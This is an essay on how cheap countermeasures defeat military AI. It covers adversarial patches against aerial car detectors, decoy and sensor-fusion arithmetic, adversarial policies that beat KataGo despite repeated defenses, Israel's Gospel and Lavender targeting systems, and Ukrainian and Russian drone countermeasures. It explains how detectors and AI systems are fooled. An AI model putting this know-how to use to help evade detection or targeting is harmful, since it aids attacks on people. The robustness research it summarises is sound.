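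Central Command responded with a series of trials called Desert Sentry. It wanted analysts who spotted a new disguise to label fresh pictures and retrain the model themselves, without writing code. About 100 companies applied, and in September 2024 five were about to give their tools to groups of users to grade. If this works, a disguise may protect an enemy for days instead of months. As with roadside bombs, each side would be racing to adapt to the other. The enemy would still act first, and retraining would depend on a person noticing that there is a plane under the tires.

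### Printed patches from the laboratory to the car roof

Tires and boxes are crude tricks, but researchers have also looked for the smallest change that will fool a model. In 2013 they found that changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to see could make an image classifier mislabel it. An input altered on purpose to make a model misread it is called an adversarial example.

Changing an image's pixels requires access to the image after the camera has taken it, which a low-technology force does not have. Later researchers therefore altered objects in the scene instead. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reviews printed eyeglass frames used to attack face recognition, printed markings on road signs, and a printed patch that hid a person from a detector at ground level. A similar patch on the roof of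 a launcher would be useful to a poor army if it worked against detectors viewing it from the air.

In 2026, Woo and Lee designed patches to fool a detector that finds cars in aerial pictures, then printed them and photographed them outdoors. In computer tests, strips placed around the car worked best, cutting the detector's score for the presence of an object by about 86 percent. Outdoors, a patch on the roof worked better because it stayed visible to the camera. It reduced the score to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level. The attack therefore worked in the real world, but the computer tests had ranked the placements wrongly, and adding simulated weather during the design did not reliably help. The detector was YOLOv3, an old design, and Woo and Lee knew everything about its inner workings.

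Shrestha and colleagues designed their patches to account for physical limits. A printer cannot reproduce every color on a screen, a truck has limited flat roof space, and a camera high overhead blurs fine detail. They scored the patches under 13 test conditions and compared each one with a control patch of the same size. The best gain over the control was about 12 percentage points against models that outline objects pixel by pixel, and at most 2.6 points against detectors. When they printed decals and tested them physically, they detected no effect. That test was too small to rule out an effect as large as the simulated one, since it could exclude only a success rate above 13.3 percent.

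In one earlier study they review, printed patches did work against an overhead detector. Another concluded that the real-world threat was lower than people had thought. The findings differ partly because patches lose their effect as the camera moves away.

The control patches may be the most useful part of the work for anyone worried about low-technology adversaries. Most of the raw success against detectors came from putting an object of that size on the vehicle, whatever its pattern. A force without a laboratory therefore gives up little by using a tarpaulin. The designers of both patches had a copy of the target model in some form, but a force using a tarpaulin doesn't need one.

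### Maven's score and the arithmetic of decoys

In tests, human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps identified about 84 percent of objects correctly, and Maven about 60 percent. The figures come from 2024 press accounts and predate Maven's use in Iran, so they are a poor guide to its current performance. They also don't measure speed. A detector that finds 60 percent of the targets in footage nobody would otherwise watch is still useful, provided that analysts keep searching for the other 40 percent after the software marks what it found.

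A single percentage also leaves out how often the detector flags the wrong objects and how many such objects there are, a number the enemy controls. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of real launchers and 20 percent of decoys. If an army faces 100 of each, the detector flags 90 launchers and 20 decoys, so 90 of its 110 flags, or 82 percent, are correct.

Now the enemy builds 300 more decoys. The detector works exactly as before, but it flags 80 decoys instead of 20. Only 90 of its 170 flags are real, or 53 percent. The general formula is

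share of flags that are real = (R × h) / (R × h + D × f)

where R is the number of real launchers, D the number of decoys, h the share of launchers the detector flags and f the share of decoys it flags. An engineer can measure h and f before the war. D can change every week.

If one decoy in five is mistaken for a real launcher, an army that fires at everything the detector flags wastes one weapon for every five decoys. The enemy spends less than the army wastes if each decoy costs less than a fifth of the weapon's price, as plywood decoys do. Ordinary traffic also produces false flags, at no cost to the enemy. If the detector mistakes only 1 percent of farm trucks for launchers, a province with 10,000 farm trucks will produce 100 false flags, more than the 90 correct ones.

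A second sensor helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, as they might be if it is a radar that responds to metal instead of shape. Suppose it also flags 90 percent of launchers and 20 percent of decoys, and the army acts only when both sensors flag an object. Both will flag 81 percent of the launchers (0.9 × 0.9) and only 4 percent of the decoys (0.2 × 0.2).

| Decoys facing 100 launchers | Sensors that must agree | Launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of flags that are real |
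|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| 400 | One | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| 100 | Two, independent | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| 400 | Two, independent | 81 | 16 | 84% |

The second sensor more than offsets the extra decoys. The enemy would need 1,800 decoys to push the share back down to 53 percent. But the second sensor also makes the army miss 19 launchers instead of 10, so it may be a bad choice if each launcher can hit a city.

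These results hold only if the two sensors' errors are independent. Suppose the enemy puts enough metal in its dummies that every decoy that fools the camera also fools the radar. Both sensors still flag 81 launchers, but now they also both flag 80 decoys, and the share of real targets falls to 50 percent. That is slightly worse than the camera did alone, yet the staff would believe the targets had been confirmed. General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, described the same problem for those who build decoys. In remarks quoted by The War Zone, he said that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, and that American decoys would have to mimic a real aircraft's signature and routine.

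Most research on fooling several sensors at once concerns driverless cars, which combine cameras with radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on these systems, lists some against each type of sensor, including metal-foil objects that mislead radar. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which 3D-printed objects fooled camera and lidar together and evaded every combined detector tested. In 2024 another team used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar at once. Combining sensors can even add a weakness, because an attacker can exploit the step where software aligns data from different sensors.

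These experiments took place at road distances, against systems that the researchers had time to study, and identifying a launcher from a drone is a different problem. But they undermine the assumption that a second sensor is independent just because it works on different physics. Sensors are more likely to fail separately if the enemy does not know about one of them, or if one is a patrol that can inspect a suspected plywood decoy up close.

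### A superhuman program with a blind spot

The game of Go allows a clean test of whether these failures disappear as models improve, because Go programs became much better than any human years ago. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker could query a copy of KataGo without limit but could not see its weights. The first version learned to trick KataGo into ending the game early, when the attacker was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the protected KataGo, and it exploited a more serious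 weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring.

This attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Giving KataGo more time to search helped only partly. It still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until just before the capture. The Air Force model failed in the same way, but KataGo is a far stronger system.

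The attacker plays badly. *Human games*, the project's record of matches against people, shows Tony Wang, a novice, beating it easily. Yet the attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals. KataGo was the best player overall, but it lost to a weak opponent that had specialized in exploiting its one mistake.

People can also use the trick without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. Pelrine was a strong amateur, ranked at about sixth dan, which *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares to an international master in chess. A casual player probably could not have won this way, but other people have since used the trick, and it also worked on Go programs that the attacker had never practiced against.

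KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and thousands of games against enthusiasts and professionals had not exposed the weakness. People play KataGo to play good Go, so they rarely chose positions that only a bad player would. Military exercises may miss weaknesses for the same reason if the people playing the enemy fight as doctrine expects.

The comparison with war has limits. The attacker needed about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo and unlimited practice against an opponent that never changed, and few militias have either. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In other respects, Go is easier for the defender than war, because an opponent can only place a stone or pass and cannot hide the board from the program.

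### Whether the defenses held

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions that contained the trap. The original attacker soon won almost no games. After the researchers trained it further against the improved KataGo, it won 47 percent of its games by using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defenses more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One was the developer's own, with more than twice as much of the special training. A new attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56 percent of games, even when KataGo searched deeply. Another attacker won 91 percent of games against a slightly older version that searched less deeply. It used a trick unrelated to rings, which led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

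Next they ran a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the current attacker, and a new attacker then learned to beat KataGo. The final KataGo defeated every earlier attacker nearly every time, but the last attacker still won 42 percent of games against it at the deepest search setting. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing, won 81 percent of games at a shallower setting but only 4 percent when KataGo searched more.

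For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced the program's type of neural network, in case the old design caused the weakness. The new program lost 78 percent of its games to a ring attack. The researchers suspect the real cause is learning from self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself is not pushed to explore positions that neither copy would choose.

Defense is still useful. Each defense made attacks harder, and any particular trick was easy to block. But the defended programs could not apply what they had learned to the next variant, although the rings look much alike to a person and a novice can learn to avoid all of them after a short explanation. The record for image models is similar. *Position* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers design a defense against one kind of attack and others then break it with another kind.

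DARPA has funded work on this problem for years. Its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception program, which began in 2019, produced public tools for testing models against attacks. SABER, launched in 2025, is meant to build a red team that attacks the military's own battlefield AI. The Go experiments suggest that this is a sensible way to spend money. In the nine-round arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Good attacks to train on were therefore scarce, though the eight Marines at the traffic circle came up with three in a day.

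## Israel's border sensors and targeting systems, 2021 to 2024

In May 2021, Israel fought an 11-day war against Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza. The Israeli military relied heavily on machine learning and called it the first AI war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *The AI game changer*. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) recounts that one system identified the leaders of Hamas's missile units and its anti-tank fighters. Also in 2021, Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic eavesdropping agency, published a book on where this technology could lead. Arab News quotes him imagining 80,000 targets ready before a war and 1,500 new ones each day of fighting. He called the people who approved targets "the bottleneck."

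The campaign left Israel's leaders confident. According to DW, the military said it had destroyed large parts of Hamas's tunnel network and that a new underground barrier had cut infiltration to a minimum. Months before Hamas attacked in 2023, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told his security cabinet that the 2021 campaign had deterred Hamas and that an "iron wall" was blocking it. *Lack of Security Doctrine Left Israel Vulnerable Before October 7* (Benson and Novoselsky, 2025) quotes the remarks from a report by Israel's state comptroller, the public auditor.

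Hamas had drawn the opposite conclusion. The Israeli military's inquiry later found that the 2021 war encouraged Hamas, which had gained support in the region without facing a major ground operation. The number of targets Israel destroyed did not predict what Hamas's leaders would do next. Mattis had made the same point when he said nobody could calculate how a government would respond to a blackout.

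### The barrier around Gaza

Israel completed the barrier in December 2021. Hamas had used tunnels to get under the border in the 2014 war, so the builders sank a concrete wall into the ground and fitted it with sensors. A fence about 20 feet high stood above it. Rubin and Morris's *How Hamas broke through Israel's border defenses during Oct. 7 attack* describes watchtowers with cameras and machine guns, which used thermal sensors and radar and were partly automatic and partly remote-controlled. Like Igloo White, the barrier detected movement and alerted people in a control room. Little of what is publicly known about it involves machine learning.

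Most of the barrier's budget was spent on its underground section. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing an investigation by the Israeli channel N12, puts the total at 5 billion shekels, of which 122 million, or about 2.4 percent, went to the fence above ground. One senior officer said the fence could only delay attackers by 15 minutes and was no defense against explosives or a tractor. The Defense Ministry replied that it had built the fence to stop infiltration, as the military had asked, and not a mass breach with explosives. It added that the barrier had disrupted more than 30 tunnels and prevented new ones. The underground section does seem to have worked, since Hamas gave up on tunneling into Israel and planned to cross above ground instead, which in Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms changed the problem.

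A 15-minute delay helps only if soldiers can arrive in that time. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the inquiry found confidence in the barrier led the army to station fewer troops along the border. At worst, the regional command planned for about 70 attackers coming through at two places. A journalist who lived near the fence recalled that combat units had guarded every village there until the army moved them to the West Bank. The barrier made the reduction look safe, but it was not the only cause, because the army had other reasons for wanting those troops in the West Bank.

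The barrier was also less advanced than its reputation. The Times of Israel reported that soldiers who had watched its screens told a civilian commission that the cameras often broke and the observation balloons were down for most of a year. An officer told N12 that two robots patrolled the fence only when journalists visited. Some of the technology that failed in October 2023 had therefore been publicized but was rarely in operation. Langotsky, a former adviser on tunnel warfare, had suggested an exercise in which someone would play Hamas and look for ways through the wall, but he did not think the army ever held one.

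### The attack of October 7, 2023

Hamas passed its final orders mainly by word of mouth. Before 4 a.m., commanders told the men who attended its regular drills to go to dawn prayers. An hour later, the commanders told them to fetch their weapons and gather at particular landmarks. The Irish Times' *Word of mouth, a sudden dawning, and a deadly Hamas attack* (2023), which draws partly on the interrogation of captured fighters, describes how the message passed from battalion commanders to platoon leaders to squads of about a dozen. The men learned their targets from written orders at about 6 a.m., half an hour before the attack.

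Hamas did not keep everything secret. Its members activated Israeli SIM cards during the night. Israeli intelligence also noticed fighters disappearing into tunnels and preparations to launch rockets. Officers discussed these signs by phone and WhatsApp but did not reinforce the border.

At 6:29 a.m., Hamas began firing thousands of rockets. Israeli soldiers took cover below their lookout posts, and the noise of the Iron Dome missile defenses drowned out the gunfire of snipers shooting at the cameras. Commercial drones dropped explosives on the watchtowers and their machine guns. Other drones hit the cellular towers that carried the system's signals, so soldiers in the control rooms received no alarm when attackers broke through, according to *How Israel's Feared Security Services Failed to Stop Hamas's Attack* in The New York Times. Fighters then blew holes in the fence, drove through on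 motorcycles, and used bulldozers to widen the gaps for trucks.

Early press reports overestimated the number of drones and underestimated the number of attackers. Rubin and Morris, writing within weeks of the attack, reported more than 100 drones and at least 1,500 attackers at some 30 points. The inquiry's figures, published by JNS, were 57 drones and about 5,500 attackers at 114 points. A few dozen cheap drones were enough because the cameras, guns and alarms depended on a few exposed towers.

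The attackers also overran the headquarters near Kibbutz Re'im that controlled the border. An Israeli reserve officer said its communications were completely destroyed, including the equipment that activated the fence's sensors. The military did not report a "combined attack" until 8:06 a.m. and declared a state of alert for war at 8:25. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people that day and took about 250 hostages.

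Zikim, a base at the northern end of the border, offers a rough comparison. Its troops belonged to a different command center, and their radios and phones kept working. The duty officer called the brigade's commander, who raced to the base and held it, though seven of his soldiers died. Zikim may have faced a weaker assault than the bases that fell, so one case can't show how much the communications mattered. Still, it supports the fragility claim better than Millennium Challenge did, because some units of the same army kept their links while others lost them.

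JNS reports that Hamas had used hundreds of soldiers' social media posts to map the base at Nahal Oz, where attackers killed 53 soldiers. Hamas knew where the war room, cameras and shelters were, and its planners recommended attacking at first light on a weekend or holiday. "Their success wasn't tech; it was preparation," the former Israeli intelligence officer Miri Eisin told Rubin and Morris. Biddle had drawn a similar lesson from the Gulf War about which armies survive against advanced weapons.

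### The warnings

Israel had Hamas's attack plan more than a year before the attack. *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago*, by Bergman and Goldman, describes the roughly 40-page document, code-named Jericho Wall, which Israeli officials judged too ambitious for Hamas to carry out. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the army's Gaza Division called the plan a "compass," meaning that Hamas knew where it wanted to go but had not got there yet. N12 found that Israel had received a version as early as 2018.

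In July 2023, an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the document. The fighters had used the same verse of the Quran that opened it. A colonel called the exercise "totally imaginative" and advised patience, The Jerusalem Post reports. Some colleagues backed the analyst, and one cited 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel by attacking on Yom Kippur. At the end of September, she contacted the Gaza Division again about unusual activity. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* reports that the division's intelligence officer thought a raid unlikely and put off the discussion until after Sukkot, a holiday that ended the day before Hamas attacked.

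Even officers who took Jericho Wall, Hamas's attack plan, seriously were misled by their own assumptions. In July 2022, Brigadier General Yaron Finkelman ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but nobody carried them out. He predicted that Hamas could achieve surprise only by disguising an attack as a drill, or if Israel mistook its preparations for a defensive alert. At 3 a.m. on October 7, 2023, Finkelman, by then in charge of the southern front, suggested that Hamas's activity was either a drill or a defensive alert, the same two misreadings he had described.

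Losing the sensors and misjudging Hamas were separate failures, and the misjudgment probably did more damage. Even with working cameras, Israel had too few soldiers at the border to stop thousands of attackers. If commanders had believed the analyst, they could have put troops and tanks behind the fence, and the drones would have mattered much less.

It is harder to say how far technology caused the misjudgment. According to LBC, the inquiry found that soldiers "were addicted to the precise intelligence information" and did not challenge it enough. Roni Numa, the retired general who is investigating how the military handled Jericho Wall, said in July 2026 that he was shocked to find units that had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes him as saying that a listener also knows the culture and can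 interpret what people mean. In *50 years and one day* (2026), Michael Milshtein, a former Israeli intelligence officer, also criticizes trust in technology over cultural understanding.

But the surveillance also produced the warning. The analyst who understood the exercise worked for Unit 8200 and used its material, and a later review panel concluded that the army had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence," according to i24NEWS. More listeners might have noticed more, but the analyst's superiors ignored her warning. Israel's leaders had also misread their enemy in 1973, without any of this software. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph told Milshtein that the conformity was worse in 2023, because in 1973 many intelligence officers had warned of war and their chief overruled them.

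The Jerusalem Post reports that Hamas came close to invading in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023, and that Israeli intelligence learned of all three occasions only from prisoners and documents captured during the war, not from intercepts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the military's investigation of itself. Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the attack.

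### Gospel and Lavender

Israel answered the attack with a bombing campaign in Gaza that used up targets faster than analysts could find them by hand. Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to strike, helped supply more. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* says Gospel combines phone messages, satellite images, drone video and seismic sensor readings to suggest Hamas compounds, bases and homes as targets. Analysts review the suggestions and send approved targets to the air force, navy and army through an app called Pillar of Fire. Gospel could produce more than 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year found by officers working by hand. As with Maven, these figures measure output, and Israel has published nothing showing how many targets were correct or worth bombing.

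Lavender marks people instead of buildings. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed it in April 2024 in the Israeli magazine +972, citing six anonymous intelligence officers. They said it had identified as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. In the first weeks of the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking the raw intelligence behind each name. According to the article, as quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, although the army knew that about 10 percent of the names were errors. A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked man returned home, often to his family, according to The Conversation.

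At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five 40-hour weeks. If the 10 percent error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there. Checking that a target is male would catch few of them, since a man who shares a name or a phone with a militant would pass. Abraham's sources said the error rate came from a manual check of several hundred names. They also said the list grew or shrank depending on how broadly officers defined a militant. A broader definition could easily bring more errors than the sample had shown.

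The military disputes much of this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. An intelligence official said in a Washington Post article carried by the NZ Herald that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. The military also told the Post that its tools had, "if anything," reduced harm to civilians and made targeting more accurate, but it released no error rate of its own.

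Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. The officers were in a position to know, and several described the same practices, but their accounts reached the public through one journalist. According to Fortune (2024), +972 shared the accounts with The Guardian, so The Guardian's reporting does not independently confirm them. A signature could still follow a review of only 20 seconds. CSIS reports that commanders demanded more targets and that analysts increasingly deferred to the machine, which suggests that pressure from commanders mattered as much as faith in the software.

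Some of the most serious allegations concern human decisions. Abraham's sources said the army had permitted strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, which the military denied. Deciding how many civilian deaths to accept for a target is judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. Even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have changed such a rule, and would have identified more people to whom it applied.

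### Tunnels and long target lists

In early 2024, Israeli officials estimated that Hamas had between 350 and 450 miles of tunnels, far more than they had thought before the war. Phones, drones and satellites reveal much less about people underground. A system that searches such data for targets will tend to list what it can detect, such as houses, offices and men who use phones, and miss the most valuable targets. Bombing a building over a shaft may also leave the tunnel usable. The Where's Daddy? system was one way around the problem, since a fighter who is safe in a tunnel is exposed when he goes home, but bombing him there was also likely to kill his relatives.

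Israel killed thousands of fighters and many commanders, including Hamas's military chief, Mohammed Deif, who died in an air strike in July 2024. But Yahya Sinwar, who led Hamas in Gaza, avoided electronics, used couriers and spent much of his time underground. He survived a year of the most intensive targeting campaign in Israel's history. In October 2024, ordinary ground troops killed him in Rafah after a chance encounter, without knowing who he was. In January 2025, the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many new fighters as it had lost. By then Israel had struck tens of thousands of targets, but Hamas still controlled much of Gaza's population.

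### Hezbollah's pagers

Couriers and tunnels did not protect Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement. It began firing into northern Israel the day after the Hamas attack, and Israel responded by tracking and killing its commanders. In February 2024, Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told his followers to get rid of their mobile phones, which he compared to spies. Many relied instead on pagers that only receive messages and so send out no signal that an enemy can use to locate the owner.

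Israeli intelligence had anticipated the demand for pagers and, working through front companies, sold Hezbollah about 5,000 with a small explosive charge inside the battery, where inspections missed it. On September 17, 2024, Israel sent a signal that set off thousands of them at once. The next day it detonated walkie-talkies, a type it had begun selling to Hezbollah about ten years earlier. The two attacks killed about 40 people, including children, and wounded more than 3,000. Human rights experts at the United Nations condemned them as violations of international law because nobody could know who would be near each device.

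Hezbollah could no longer trust its equipment, and meeting in person was dangerous too. On September 20, an air strike in Beirut killed Ibrahim Aqil, a top commander, and senior officers of the elite Radwan force meeting in a basement. Three days later, Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in a day, and Lebanon's health ministry counted more than 500 dead. On September 27, Israeli aircraft dropped dozens of heavy bombs on an underground headquarters and killed Nasrallah. His expected successor, Hashem Safieddine, died in another strike a week later.

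Hezbollah's switch to simpler technology made it vulnerable. It replaced phones, which Israel could track, with thousands of pagers of the same model, bought through one supplier, and Israel was able to build the pagers itself. The Pentagon's reliance on a single company for Maven's language model is the same kind of weakness, though the consequences were far milder. Avoiding electronics would have been safer but slow. Hamas could use word of mouth to start an attack it had rehearsed for months, but Hezbollah needed a constant flow of messages to command thousands of fighters through nearly a year of war.

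The campaign against Hezbollah is strong evidence that superior information can defeat an enemy who hides, but weaker evidence of AI's value. The decisive steps were years of spying and a false supply chain, and Israel has disclosed little about software's role in the strikes that followed. Israel had also focused far more on Hezbollah after their 2006 war, which had disappointed Israel, while it treated Hamas as a secondary threat. Three months before October 7, Netanyahu had ordered the military to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank.

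Hezbollah kept firing rockets after Israel killed its top leaders. Israeli troops invaded southern Lebanon on October 1, 2024, to clear the border villages, but Hezbollah still fired about 250 rockets and other projectiles on November 24. It had promised to keep firing until the war in Gaza ended, but it accepted a ceasefire on November 27 while that war continued.

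## Cheap countermeasures in Ukraine and the Red Sea, 2022 to 2025

Israel spent years preparing to use Hezbollah's pagers and walkie-talkies against it. In Ukraine, which Russia invaded in February 2022, the Russian and Ukrainian armies have been finding ways to defeat each other's equipment within months, and more recently within weeks. Both armies use AI as well as nets, dummies and pack animals.

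Meduza (2025) reports that Ukraine lost almost all its large Turkish-made Bayraktar attack drones in the war's first months because they could not survive among so many air defenses. Small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a camera and usually crashes into the target, took over much of the work. Ukraine made more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

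### Nets, dummies and donkeys

Ukrainian tank platoon commander Valentyn Bohdanov said in Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) that tanks "won't enter an open field" because drones would hit them repeatedly. His own tank stays hidden under webbing. Crews also stop some drones by welding metal cages onto vehicles and hanging nylon nets.

A net also changes how a vehicle looks to a computer-vision model. The Ukrainian defense ministry's AI team, called Avengers, therefore tests its models on pictures of tanks under nets, in bushes and in unusual colors, and keeps those pictures out of the training data.

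Both armies set out wooden and inflatable dummies, including tanks and artillery. CSIS gives conflicting accounts of how well AI copes with them. The summary of its paper says the software counters decoys that deceive the human eye, but the body describes decoys confusing both algorithms and human operators. Both can be true, since a model trained on older dummies may fail on newer ones. Ukraine's defense ministry said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) that its drones now compare an object's shape, surface and engine heat. If Russian engineers know this, they can try putting heaters inside dummies to imitate engine heat.

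On September 7, 2025, Russia launched 805 Shahed attack drones and decoys at Ukraine, its largest drone attack of the war up to then, according to The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025). Missiles that can shoot down a Shahed cost more than ten times as much as the drone, so Ukraine built cheap interceptor drones. Russia then began mass-producing drones that use radio detectors to sense an approaching interceptor and swerve automatically.

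Soldiers have also begun advancing in small groups, often on foot and sometimes on motorcycles. CSIS reports that as AI-enabled drones got better at finding vehicles, the Russian army began carrying troops and supplies by donkey and horse, and Ukrainian soldiers used hand carts. Viktor Sobolev, a Russian general, argued that losing a donkey was better than losing two men in a car.

These methods keep people alive, but a donkey carries far less than a truck, and an army that is afraid to mass its tanks can seldom break through quickly. The drones therefore weaken an enemy even when they hit nothing, and the hunt for Scuds may have had the same effect in 1991.

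### Jammers and cables

An FPV pilot needs a radio link to see through the drone's camera and steer. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut the link within 200 to 300 meters, and larger jammers cover wider areas. Ukraine also uses jammers, and Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded its drone forces, said that they often interfered with Ukrainian drones.

Foreign equipment performed poorly at first. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements dating from the early 2010s, when the expected enemies, in Iraq and Afghanistan, did little jamming. The X2 could not change frequencies, so Russian jammers cut its range and communications. Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement.

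A simpler answer to jamming is a fiber-optic cable, as thin as fishing line, that unwinds behind the drone and carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to block. According to the Washington Examiner's *How drone warfare developed in Ukraine in 2025*, Russia pioneered these drones while driving Ukrainian troops out of its Kursk region, then spread them along the whole front in 2025. Ukraine adopted them too, but Ukraine's Arms Monitor judged that Russia was ahead in production. The cable limits the drone's reach, which CSIS put at up to 10 kilometers. Bomb makers in Iraq had accepted a similar limit on range when they went back to detonating bombs by wire.

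### Equipment that lasts six weeks

The Strategist gives dated figures for how long a new battlefield technology stayed in service before something replaced it:

| Period | Time in service |
|---|---|
| 2022 | About seven months |
| 2023 | Five to six months |
| 2024 | Three to four months |
| Early 2025 | Four to six weeks |

The article gives no source for these figures, and an army may replace a device that still works because it has found a better one. But other accounts describe a similar pace. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, told CSIS of a "six week learning cycle," and *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) describes development that would normally take years shrinking to weeks or even days.

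At this pace, how quickly engineers can retrain a model may matter more than how accurate it is at release. Ukraine's Zvook system uses microphones and AI to recognize drones and cruise missiles by their sound. When Russia introduces a new type, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then updates every station remotely. That week is about 3 percent of the service life of a drone used for seven months, but 17 to 25 percent for one used for four to six weeks, not counting the time needed to train the model. At a six-week pace, the enemy could change its equipment four times between the twice-yearly updates that worried US Central Command.

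A model can also lose its value without any countermeasure, when an ordinary change in the war causes distribution shift. In early 2022, the Avengers team trained models on footage from fixed cameras along highways, where Russian columns were driving toward Kyiv and other cities. After the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, the team's new footage came from drones, which showed vehicles at different angles and sizes, so the old models were much less useful.

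The team responded by writing common rules for labeling images and building one large military dataset. The team and outside developers then trained many small models, each for a particular kind of footage. According to CSIS, these did much better than a single general-purpose model, and engineers can retrain them quickly. Ukraine can do this because the war produces tens of terabytes of new data a day. An army at peace doesn't get this data, so its models may be furthest out of date when a war begins.

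Certification can take longer than retraining. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian nonprofit that supplies the army with technology, told The Strategist that officials took nine months to certify a mobile drone-repair workshop, although her group had written the criteria. Even in 2022, few new devices lasted nine months.

### Guidance after the link is gone

Ukraine also uses AI to get around jamming. For $50 to $100, the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a small camera and computer that fit onto ordinary FPV drones. The pilot flies toward the target, finds it on the screen and flips a switch. The software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it. Another Ukrainian product, ZIR, can lock on from a kilometer away, well outside the range of a portable jammer, so the drone no longer needs its radio link by the time it enters the jammed area.

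According to CSIS, this kind of guidance raises drones' hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so units can use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If a plain drone costs $500 and hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300 in drones. Adding a $100 module that raises the hit rate to 75 percent would reduce the cost per hit to $800.

CSIS's sources included manufacturers with products to sell, so the rates may be optimistic. Highly skilled pilots already hit between 30 and 50 percent of the time, so they have less to gain from the software. The software also tends to hit a tank somewhere other than its weakest point, which may disable the tank without destroying it. Still, even half the claimed success rate would be about double the usual rate.

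The AI takes over when the drone's communications link fails, so the force depends less on the link than it did before. This is good evidence against the fragility claim. But the software does not correct the pilot's earlier mistakes, so if the pilot locks onto an inflatable tank, the drone will hit it.

Such guidance was still uncommon through 2025. In 2024, Ukraine built nearly two million drones of all kinds and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. The Institute for the Study of War found in mid-2025 that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard called the current technology "task-level autonomy," meaning the software handles steps such as tracking a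 target or the final approach.

### The strike on Russia's bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used drones it had smuggled into Russia to attack long-range bombers at their bases. One base, in Siberia, was more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine.

Vasyl Maliuk, head of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), described the preparations in the agency's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis between human intelligence*. Agents set up a logistics company in Chelyabinsk, Russia, near an office of Russia's security service. They bought five trucks and hired local drivers. The SBU hid 150 FPV drones in wooden cabins, with solar panels and batteries to keep them charged, and the drivers delivered the cabins near the airfields without knowing what was inside. The agents had already left Russia when the roofs opened by remote control and the drones took off.

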